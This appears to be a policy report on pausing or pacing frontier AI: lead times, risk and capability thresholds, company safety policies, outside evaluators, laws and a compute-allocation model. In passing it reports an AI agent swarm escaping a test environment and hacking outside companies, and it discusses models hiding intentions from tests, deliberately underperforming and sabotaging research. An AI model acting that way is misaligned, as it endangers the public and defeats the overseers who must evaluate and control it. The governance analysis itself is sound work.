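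But the cap doesn't make the firm reveal what it knows. If the firm has private evidence that the risk is 30 percent, it will still go as fast as the cap allows, and society will be worse off than if the regulator had seen that evidence. The guarantee holds only on average over everything the firm might learn, so some outcomes can still be terrible. This is a strong reason to combine the cap with reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers.

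According to a second theorem, if the number of possible technology levels is finite, then among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The regulator therefore doesn't need a binding promise, which is useful because governments are bad at keeping promises about technology policy.

Both theorems assume one firm, a technology level the regulator can observe, and a cap it can enforce perfectly. They don't cover a firm that has foreign rivals or can train models in secret. The regulator must also estimate the probability that the technology is bad, and a poor estimate will lead to a poor cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor compliance. They also think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models have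 not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. Proposals to write speed limits into law therefore need much more support than the theorems provide.

### Would a pause end?

The option value of waiting depends on the regulator being able to resume afterward. In the two-period example with q at 0.5, suppose the pause has probability z of never ending, in which case the technology is lost. Waiting is then worth 0.52 × (1 − z), which is better than going ahead only if z is below 23 percent.

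Some past pauses ended within a few years. Biologists who agreed in 1974 to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms were working under safety guidelines about two years later, and the US government lifted its 2014 pause on work with altered viruses after three years. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for a planned three months and never restarted them. It closed its last reactors in 2023. Germany had already planned to phase out nuclear power before the accident, so its case suggests that a pause can become permanent where many people already want a ban, but it is weaker evidence that pauses generally do.

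A pause on AI could become permanent, as Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors did. If developers have to prove that a system is safe, they may never succeed, since a model could hide its intentions from every test. Officials may also fear the jump in capabilities when the pause ends, especially as unused computing power builds up. People who backed the pause for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, would have no interest in ending it once the safety problem was solved.

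A worldwide pause would be hard to sustain for decades. Any country that broke it could become enormously rich, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would make breaking it easier every year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the halt collapsed in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere. So a pause might end too early rather than too late. Enforcing one indefinitely might require surveillance intrusive enough to be a serious harm in itself.

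In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a pause would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry to someone on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Grace also thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are tiny compared with those of underregulating it.

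This is a good reply to the fear that humanity would *never* build advanced AI, but it is less reassuring to someone who is 60. Germany closed its nuclear reactors even though Germans still knew how nuclear power works, and a 40-year pause would be effectively permanent for most people now over 50. The importance of z, like the waiting time, therefore depends on whether the aim is the survival of humanity or of people alive today.

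A pause could also be hard to reverse because investors might not return. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart. A pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of low funding in which only gradual improvements in chips would drive progress.

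Computing power would still grow without heavy investment, because the price of computing has historically halved about every two to three years. If computing power doubles every six months with heavy investment and every two and a half years without it, the growth that investment produces in one year would otherwise take five. That would be a severe slowdown but not a permanent stop, and better algorithms, which wolajacy's account leaves out, would shorten the delay.

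Investment could also stall without a pause. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) predicts in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* that companies will have to postpone or cancel many planned AI projects because lenders are becoming reluctant and the public is hostile. In a November 2026 Bank of America survey that Stringham (2026) cites in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest AI infrastructure companies to announce lower spending within six months. If investment is that fragile, a pause could well end the boom, but avoiding one would not guarantee that the boom continued.

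Opponents of a pause can argue that it would drive investors away or that it would create a compute overhang, but each outcome makes the other less likely. If investors keep building data centres, the unused computing power may cause capabilities to jump when the pause ends. If investors leave, progress may be slow to recover, but there will be less unused computing power to cause a jump.

### How early a trigger has to be

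Governments can't stop a technology on the day it becomes dangerous, because officials first have to measure its abilities, agree on what the results mean, and make developers comply. *AI pause the case for ASAP* therefore argues against saving a pause for the last moment, since the danger would keep growing while everyone was still trying to stop. A trigger for action has to come before the danger by at least the time these steps take, which is called the lead time.

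If capability doubles every d months and the response takes r months, the trigger should be no higher than

2^(−r/d)

times the dangerous level. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose capability doubles every four months and the response takes eight. Capability will double twice before the response takes effect, so the government has to act at a quarter of the dangerous level.

| Time to respond | Trigger if capability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 2 months |
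|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/2 of the dangerous level | 1/4 |
| 8 months | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 14 months | 1/11 | 1/128 |

The four-month figure has some basis. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimated that this length was doubling about every four months (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland). But task length doesn't measure danger. A system that can do tasks twice as long may be no more able to take over, or it may have gained the one ability it still needed to do so.

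Nobody has measured how quickly a government could respond to dangerous AI. The last row of the table uses the 14 months between President Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous virus research and the policy that followed it. The order suspended funding in the meantime, which suggests that officials can act quickly when they already control the money. They don't control the funding of private AI companies.

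The trigger should be lower still if tests understate what a system can do. If they could understate it by a factor of two, a government that takes eight months to respond would have to act at an eighth of the dangerous level instead of a quarter. Developers' own capability thresholds need the same margin. But an earlier trigger means acting on weaker evidence of danger, with more false alarms. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and a faster response is one of the few ways to ease it.

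Bostrom worries that a pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues instead that managing to pause once would make a later pause much more likely. The history of virus research fits the second view somewhat better, since researchers halted their own work in 2012, before the government pauses of 2014 and 2025. But laboratory accidents did more to bring about the 2014 pause than any precedent did.

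### The forecasts of November 2026

The time left to respond may be very short. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, published on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

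Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. From this, they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Their simpler methods put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their more detailed model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. A government that noticed the acceleration in November 2026 and took eight months to respond would act in July 2027, five months after that median.

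These dates are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible errors. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding also moved forward by about a year and a half in the first quarter of 2026.

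Unreliable forecasts are a reason to prepare sooner, because a forecast that can shift by 18 months in one quarter can't reliably give eight months' warning. A trigger tied to measured abilities would at least adjust to the technology's progress, unlike a date set in law.

### Building the brakes in advance

Societies can shorten the lead time by doing the slow work before anyone needs to stop. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls this "building the brakes". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that societies should gain the ability to restrain AI even if they are not yet convinced they must use it. Someone who accepts that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but opposes creating any means of doing so, is in effect planning to die if slowing down proves necessary.

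Brakes can be worth more than an immediate pause. In the two-period example, suppose development continues and, if the technology is dangerous, there is an even chance of a clear warning in time. Going ahead is worth 0.4 without brakes, because the warning is useless, and 0.65 with them. Waiting is worth 0.52, less than going ahead with brakes, because people lose some of the benefits to delay. Preparation would therefore be worth up to 0.25 units. This assumes that the warning comes early enough and continuing development doesn't cause the disaster first. If warnings come only after control is lost, brakes add nothing and the case for waiting is stronger.

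In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a similar case for preserving governments' options. They start from the "pacing problem", regulation scholars' term for the tendency of technology to move faster than law. They think anyone who believes transformative AI is possible has overwhelmingly strong reasons to support radical efforts to preserve those options.

The most promising way to restrain AI development is probably to control computing power, since frontier developers need huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are harder to control, and as they improve, developers can do more with any computing power that escapes the restrictions, so the restrictions become less effective over time. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules, such as a requirement for a neutral third party to certify a system before development proceeds, than about international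 ones.

Carlsmith also warns that the power to stop AI could become too concentrated, and that badly designed restraint could help authoritarian governments or provoke a backlash. Some of these trade-offs could become bad enough to make restraint the wrong choice even while misaligned AI still poses a substantial risk. These are reasons to decide in advance who may slow or stop AI development and on what evidence, because a government that improvised those rules in an emergency would probably claim broader powers.

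Governments would also need a procedure for ending a pause. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. An international body that approved new systems might have to see the algorithms behind them, which companies and governments would be reluctant to share. If governments agree on a halt first and leave approval for later, the halt could start to fail before they have agreed how to approve a safe system. They would then have to choose between extending a failing pause and letting development resume without a safety test.

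## Turning a risk estimate into a rule that triggers action

Anyone with the power to stop AI development needs a rule for when to use it. The most direct rule is a risk threshold, such as a ban on releasing any model that would add more than one epidemic per century. But nobody can measure that risk by examining the model. Measuring what a model can do is easier, so AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger specified precautions.

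Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. It would use the model to estimate the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high and which precautions would bring it back down.

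### From a risk limit to a test score

In the earlier example of home-made pathogens, a regulator might allow an AI model to add at most 0.01 epidemics a year. For dangers that already exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent increase in a common danger does far more harm than a 5 percent increase in a rare one.

Let L be the share of attackers with materials who complete the laboratory work. With 50 attempts a year and the same invented odds for the other steps, the expected number of epidemics a year is

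50 × 0.1 × L × 0.2 = L.

Without AI, L is 0.05. The model therefore exceeds the limit if it raises L above 0.06.

The regulator needs a test that can detect such a change. A randomised trial would need about 8,000 novices in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a success rate of 6 percent from one of 5 percent. The laboratory trial published in February 2026 had 153 novices in total. Evaluators would have to use something cheaper, such as a written test on fixing failed experiments, and ask specialists what score corresponds to an L of 0.06. If they say 70 percent, and the test might understate a model's ability by 10 points, the capability threshold should be 60 percent.

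A new model scores 80 percent, and the specialists think it would double L to 0.10. Without precautions, it would add 0.05 epidemics a year, five times the limit. Filters that block 90 percent of the dangerous help would lower this to 0.005. But a thief who copied the model could remove the filters. If there were a 10 percent chance that every attacker had a stolen copy, the added risk would be

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0095,

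which is barely within the limit. The regulator should therefore require protection against theft as well as filters. Even with perfect security, the same filters would not be enough for a model that more than tripled L, so the regulator also needs a higher capability threshold with stronger precautions.

Once this work is done, the company only has to compare a test score with 60 percent, but that threshold depends on every assumption in the risk model. If 500 people a year attempted an attack instead of 50, the company's model would reach the risk limit by raising L from 5 to just 5.1 percent, and a threshold of 60 percent could be much too high. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know most about their models, while governments have the intelligence on possible attackers, so neither can do the calculation well alone.

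The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's risk or abilities, and developers know it before the model exists, but it is a much worse guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need closer examination, which is roughly how the European Union's AI Act uses its threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

### Letting estimates inform the decision

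Although capability thresholds are easier to use, there are several reasons to start with risk. People care about deaths and damage, and a capability test can measure an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk also lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit. If its threshold for biology allows 100 expected deaths a year and its threshold for hacking allows one, it is probably spending its safety budget badly. A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also leaves the company free to find better precautions, whereas a rule that requires a particular filter may soon be out of date.

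Koessler and colleagues think that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable. There is little data on past incidents, and people disagree about how to weigh harms against benefits.

Even the baseline for "added risk" is unclear. If rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, each company could claim that its own model adds almost no risk, and all of them could go ahead with the release.

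A risk estimate can inform a decision without settling it. If the estimate exceeds the limit, a rule could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. The rule could also require deeper tests by outside evaluators. Koessler and colleagues would even let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too loose based on the risk model, if the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

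This flexibility makes sense when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it also gives a company that wants to release a model a plausible excuse to ignore unfavorable results. A safer version would use estimates only to tighten the rules, so that a high estimate could block a model that had passed every capability test, but a model that had failed one would stay blocked however low its risk estimate.

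### What companies have promised

Few AI companies have said how much risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who would decide.

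The standard is demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure companies' written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. But the companies could do better with methods already in use, since a company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent.

OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, has two main capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified those safeguards. But it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

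Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a company body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that reached a "critical capability level". A revision that September extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. This matters because a model that can speed up AI research may be dangerous inside the company before any customer uses it.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. In its earlier policies, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Anthropic (2026) dropped this commitment in February, in version 3 of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example,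 Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological weapons, but it lists security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model as a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's reason is that a company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. Critics saw the change as a broken promise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was largely replacing hard commitments with arguments it found reasonable.

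But the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. They already doubted that the company would pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. This seems right as a judgement of Anthropic's candour, but it also means that a regulator shouldn't count on any company's policy to stop development when stopping would be expensive.

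Companies sometimes stop without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The six-week delay is meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei may extend it in January if progress is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The announcement is good evidence that a leading company can accept a commercial cost for safety. But the pause covers release, not all development, and its end depends on whether the company is satisfied with its own work.

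### What the thresholds leave out

A list of capability thresholds can cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this their main criticism of five companies' policies from 2023 to 2025. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, but the views are their own.

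Collman and colleagues argue that mature industries assume they have missed something important and allow for it, whereas AI companies rely on somebody noticing each problem in time. In their policies, the companies also treat a test result as if it revealed everything a model can do. A test gives only a lower limit on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw out an ability and a capable model might deliberately underperform. Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the chance that it has overlooked a dangerous ability, failed to detect one or failed to contain one, and then state the total risk that remains.

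Suppose a company's list covers dangers with a combined risk of 1 percent, and its precautions remove 90 percent of that risk. If the dangers missing from the list carry another 1 percent, the total falls only from 2 percent to 1.1 percent. Further work on the listed dangers could never bring the total below 1 percent.

Koessler and colleagues would reply that an estimate of unknown dangers is mostly guesswork. Collman and colleagues accept that the number may be a guess, but think a company should publish it anyway so that others can criticise it. Their argument for publishing is stronger, because a company that goes ahead is already assuming that the risk from unknown dangers is small. But the number's unreliability is a good reason not to make it the only test for release.

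### Safety cases

Anthropic now finds it too difficult to specify in advance which tests and safeguards future models will need, so it recommends that developers across the industry give a "strong argument" that they have controlled each danger. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

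Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all of these arguments to assess misaligned AI. One of its eight main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment did exist, something would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The structure lets critics attack a particular claim, but the wording can cover large differences in risk. If "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, these two claims allow up to a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe when "very unlikely" means 1 percent, and up to 4 percent when it means 10 percent. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, but a reader can't tell from that word whether the risk is closer to 0.4 percent or 4 percent.

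### Who judges?

Even a capability threshold can leave a lot to judgement. Under most company policies, the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether they are good enough. It can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did for automated AI research in February 2026 and again by August. The current version applies if AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, which leaves open whether progress has doubled.

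METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

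The misalignment review was less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They trusted the safeguards and alignment training much less, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An argument from limited capability gets weaker with each new model, so a "low" rating from July is little evidence about next year's models.

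This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing and didn't change its conclusions.

Amodei has proposed embedding outside evaluators in each frontier company, with employee-like access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but outsiders may still be unable to check it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that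 there were redactions, so readers have to trust METR rather than Anthropic.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as a check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants might disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's published reviews are some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can criticise a release but can't prevent it.

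Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, but even that isn't always enough. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings outstanding, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

Licensed auditors could be more independent than METR if the law set rules on conflicts of interest and a regulator could remove their licences. They would still depend on the companies for fees unless someone else chose and paid them. They would also need something definite to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. An accountant can check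 whether a company has the cash it reports, but auditors have no comparable procedure for checking a claim that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely".

Regulators have the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, a view Koessler and colleagues share. They usually know less about the models than METR does, so they would probably need evidence from embedded evaluators or auditors before deciding whether development continues.

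### What the law can stop

The EU, California and the White House have each adopted measures that rely partly on companies' own policies. The measures differ most in what happens when a company decides to go ahead despite a high risk.

| Measure | What it requires | Penalty | Can it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the code give regulators a safety framework and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Regulators can restrict or recall a model in the EU, but have no general power to halt training elsewhere |
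| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state regular risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies form safety teams, set internal controls, hire auditors and have their boards review compliance | None | No |

The EU code comes closest to the chain that Koessler and colleagues propose. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, based at least on model capabilities, with a margin for error. If a model's risk exceeds the level they consider acceptable, they must reduce it before continuing, for example by withholding or withdrawing the model. But the companies choose the criteria, so a regulator that disagrees has to show that their assessment was inadequate. The AI Act does not require companies to get a licence before training a model,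 although they would need one for a nuclear reactor.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. As Stelling and colleagues note, it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise. The law could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. But it covers models in internal use, so it is more useful than a rule that applies only on release.

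The White House accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even under a binding version, a company could legally carry on after an auditor reported a serious danger, unless the accord also set a limit on risk or gave someone the power to veto a model.

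### Reporting a risk just under the limit

Suppose a law did forbid any risk above 1 percent, and a company's honest estimate was 3 percent, calculated by multiplying five numbers. If the company lowered each number by a fifth, the product would fall by about two-thirds:

0.8⁵ × 3 percent ≈ 0.98 percent.

The model would now be legal, and all five numbers could still look plausible. The company's analysts might not intend to cheat, since people who want to release a model tend to find optimistic assumptions reasonable.

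Capability thresholds create a similar incentive. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself said it changed the policy partly because the old one rewarded the company for not declaring that it had crossed a threshold. Version 3 reduces this incentive by weakening the consequences. Anthropic's reports may become more accurate as a result, but the company can now report that a risk is unacceptably high for the industry and still release the model.

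Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of the calculation to a different assessor. One might estimate how often attackers obtain a pathogen and another how often they manage to release it, so that no assessor could easily aim for a particular total. This works less well if the company chooses the assessors or decides which paths to harm they consider. Koessler and colleagues also suggest using more outside assessors and having regulators check the company's estimates or make their own.

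SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Those rules could deter outright lies, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an estimate of 0.8 percent should have been 1 percent. Publishing the reasoning behind each estimate would help more, because outside experts could notice if every doubtful assumption favoured release. A regulator that received ten estimates between 0.9 and 1 percent should also be suspicious.

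The regulator could also check a company's forecasting by requiring it to predict events it is sure to observe, such as how often monitors will catch a model breaking its restrictions over the next three months. If a company's predictions were repeatedly too low, the regulator could stop accepting its estimates of rarer and worse events. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence about those estimates, since a company might understand common failures well and still misjudge the risk of a takeover.

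The regulator could also set several limits instead of one. It might require an outside review at 0.3 percent, its own approval at 0.5 percent and a halt at 1 percent. A company that lowered its estimate from 3 percent to 0.98 percent would still need the review and the approval, and either could reveal that the risk was still about 3 percent.

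## Capping monthly risk, computing power or speed

The rules that companies and governments had adopted by 2026 mostly concerned whether a particular model was safe enough. That summer, people inside the AI companies began asking for ways to control how fast the whole industry advances. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, and that developers might have to pace AI development.

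A week later, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes the request as help in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

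By September, Amodei thought it was already necessary. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can improve itself without human involvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

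Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. That concern is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, has a more practical complaint about pacing: "no one knows what that means". The term could refer to several quite different rules, and supporters and opponents often have different ones in mind.

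### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project published four options in August 2026, after about a week of work, and called them tentative.

| Option | Example | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That no chips are training or improving models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | What each company's chips are doing |
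| Lag on research models | AI research uses only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The project would start with the simplest option and move down the list as the government became better prepared. It would use either minimum shares or a lag, but not both. The pause is a stopgap. In the example, the minimum shares would leave 5 percent of a company's compute for making its models more capable.

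Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from research that also makes models more capable. The project therefore proposes requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company has little to gain from disguising valuable research as safety work if its rivals can then read it. The government would also measure the abilities of the leading models and adjust the shares if the models were improving too quickly.

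A lag slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. It also postpones the day when an AI model is capable enough to sabotage that research or pass its own goals on to the next model.

In August the project considered the risk ceiling the best of the four if a government could run it well, because the other three limit things that are only loosely related to risk. Suppose a company could switch to a safer kind of AI that needs ten times as much computing power. Under a limit on compute, the switch would put it far behind its competitors, while a risk ceiling might let it move faster because it had switched. But the ceiling depends on subjective estimates, so an incompetent or malicious government could easily misuse it.

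### What a monthly ceiling would require

A government that imposes a ceiling will usually want to limit the delay as well, to keep a rival from catching up. Gan asks when a government can guarantee both limits. In the model, no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Getting from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would otherwise take 18 months, so it may take at most 30.

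The ceiling is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final AI model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to make a catastrophe 94 percent likely within a month. Safety research therefore has to divide that hazard by

2.82/0.0492 ≈ 57 ≈ 2^5.8,

which means halving it 5.8 times.

Gan assumes that safety knowledge accumulates and protects every later model. At full speed, 5 percent of compute goes to safety, and each month of that research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Using all the compute for safety would give safety research 20 times as much, but extra chips bring diminishing returns, so knowledge would grow only 2.7 times as fast. Hazard would then halve every 2.9 months, and the 5.8 halvings would take about 17 months.

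This fits within the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, however, it would take 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. The lowest productivity that could work is

17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

of the assumed level. Below that, no rule can keep both promises, however cleverly someone designs it.

Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it leaves no compute for developing the AI. Gan therefore constructs a policy that leaves compute for both safety research and development. For the first 12 months, companies put all their compute into safety research and stop improving their models. By the end of that year, their compute has quadrupled, so they can follow the original 18-month development path with one-eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69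 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model doesn't show whether any policy would work.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for development at full speed. The 75 percent figure is based on the higher, original productivity, so the comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit. If both cases use the original productivity, the policy leaves a 2 percent chance.

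Customers would get no AI services for 30 months. In Gan's model, they would lose only 13 percent of the value of those services over five years, because computing power and model quality grow so quickly that most of the value comes near the end. Over two years, they would lose all of it. The 13 percent also excludes the value that a catastrophe would destroy. If any catastrophe would end the services early on, full speed would deliver about a quarter of the possible five-year value on average, and the slower policy about 80 percent (0.92 × 0.87).

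If a government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, it could choose a policy that takes less value from customers. Companies would work only on safety for seven and a half months, then give 21 percent of compute to development, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose about 4 percent of the five-year value but still about half of the two-year value, and the risk of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

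These policies look less practical given the cost of chips. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless of policy, but a company with no customers for 30 months would probably struggle to finance that growth. If computing power grew more slowly, development would use a larger share of it after the first year, leaving less for safety.

### How much depends on judgement

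Gan's results follow from the assumptions, but these are judgements. The 75 percent risk, the 18 months at full speed and the one year of allowed delay come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan chose other numbers, such as the original division of compute, for illustration.

The productivity of safety research is also a judgement. Gan started from the project's guess that safety assessments would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, treated those assessments as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the beginning, and assumed the productivity that would make such a pause lower the risk by that much. A government would have no way to check whether it could count on 0.57 times this level.

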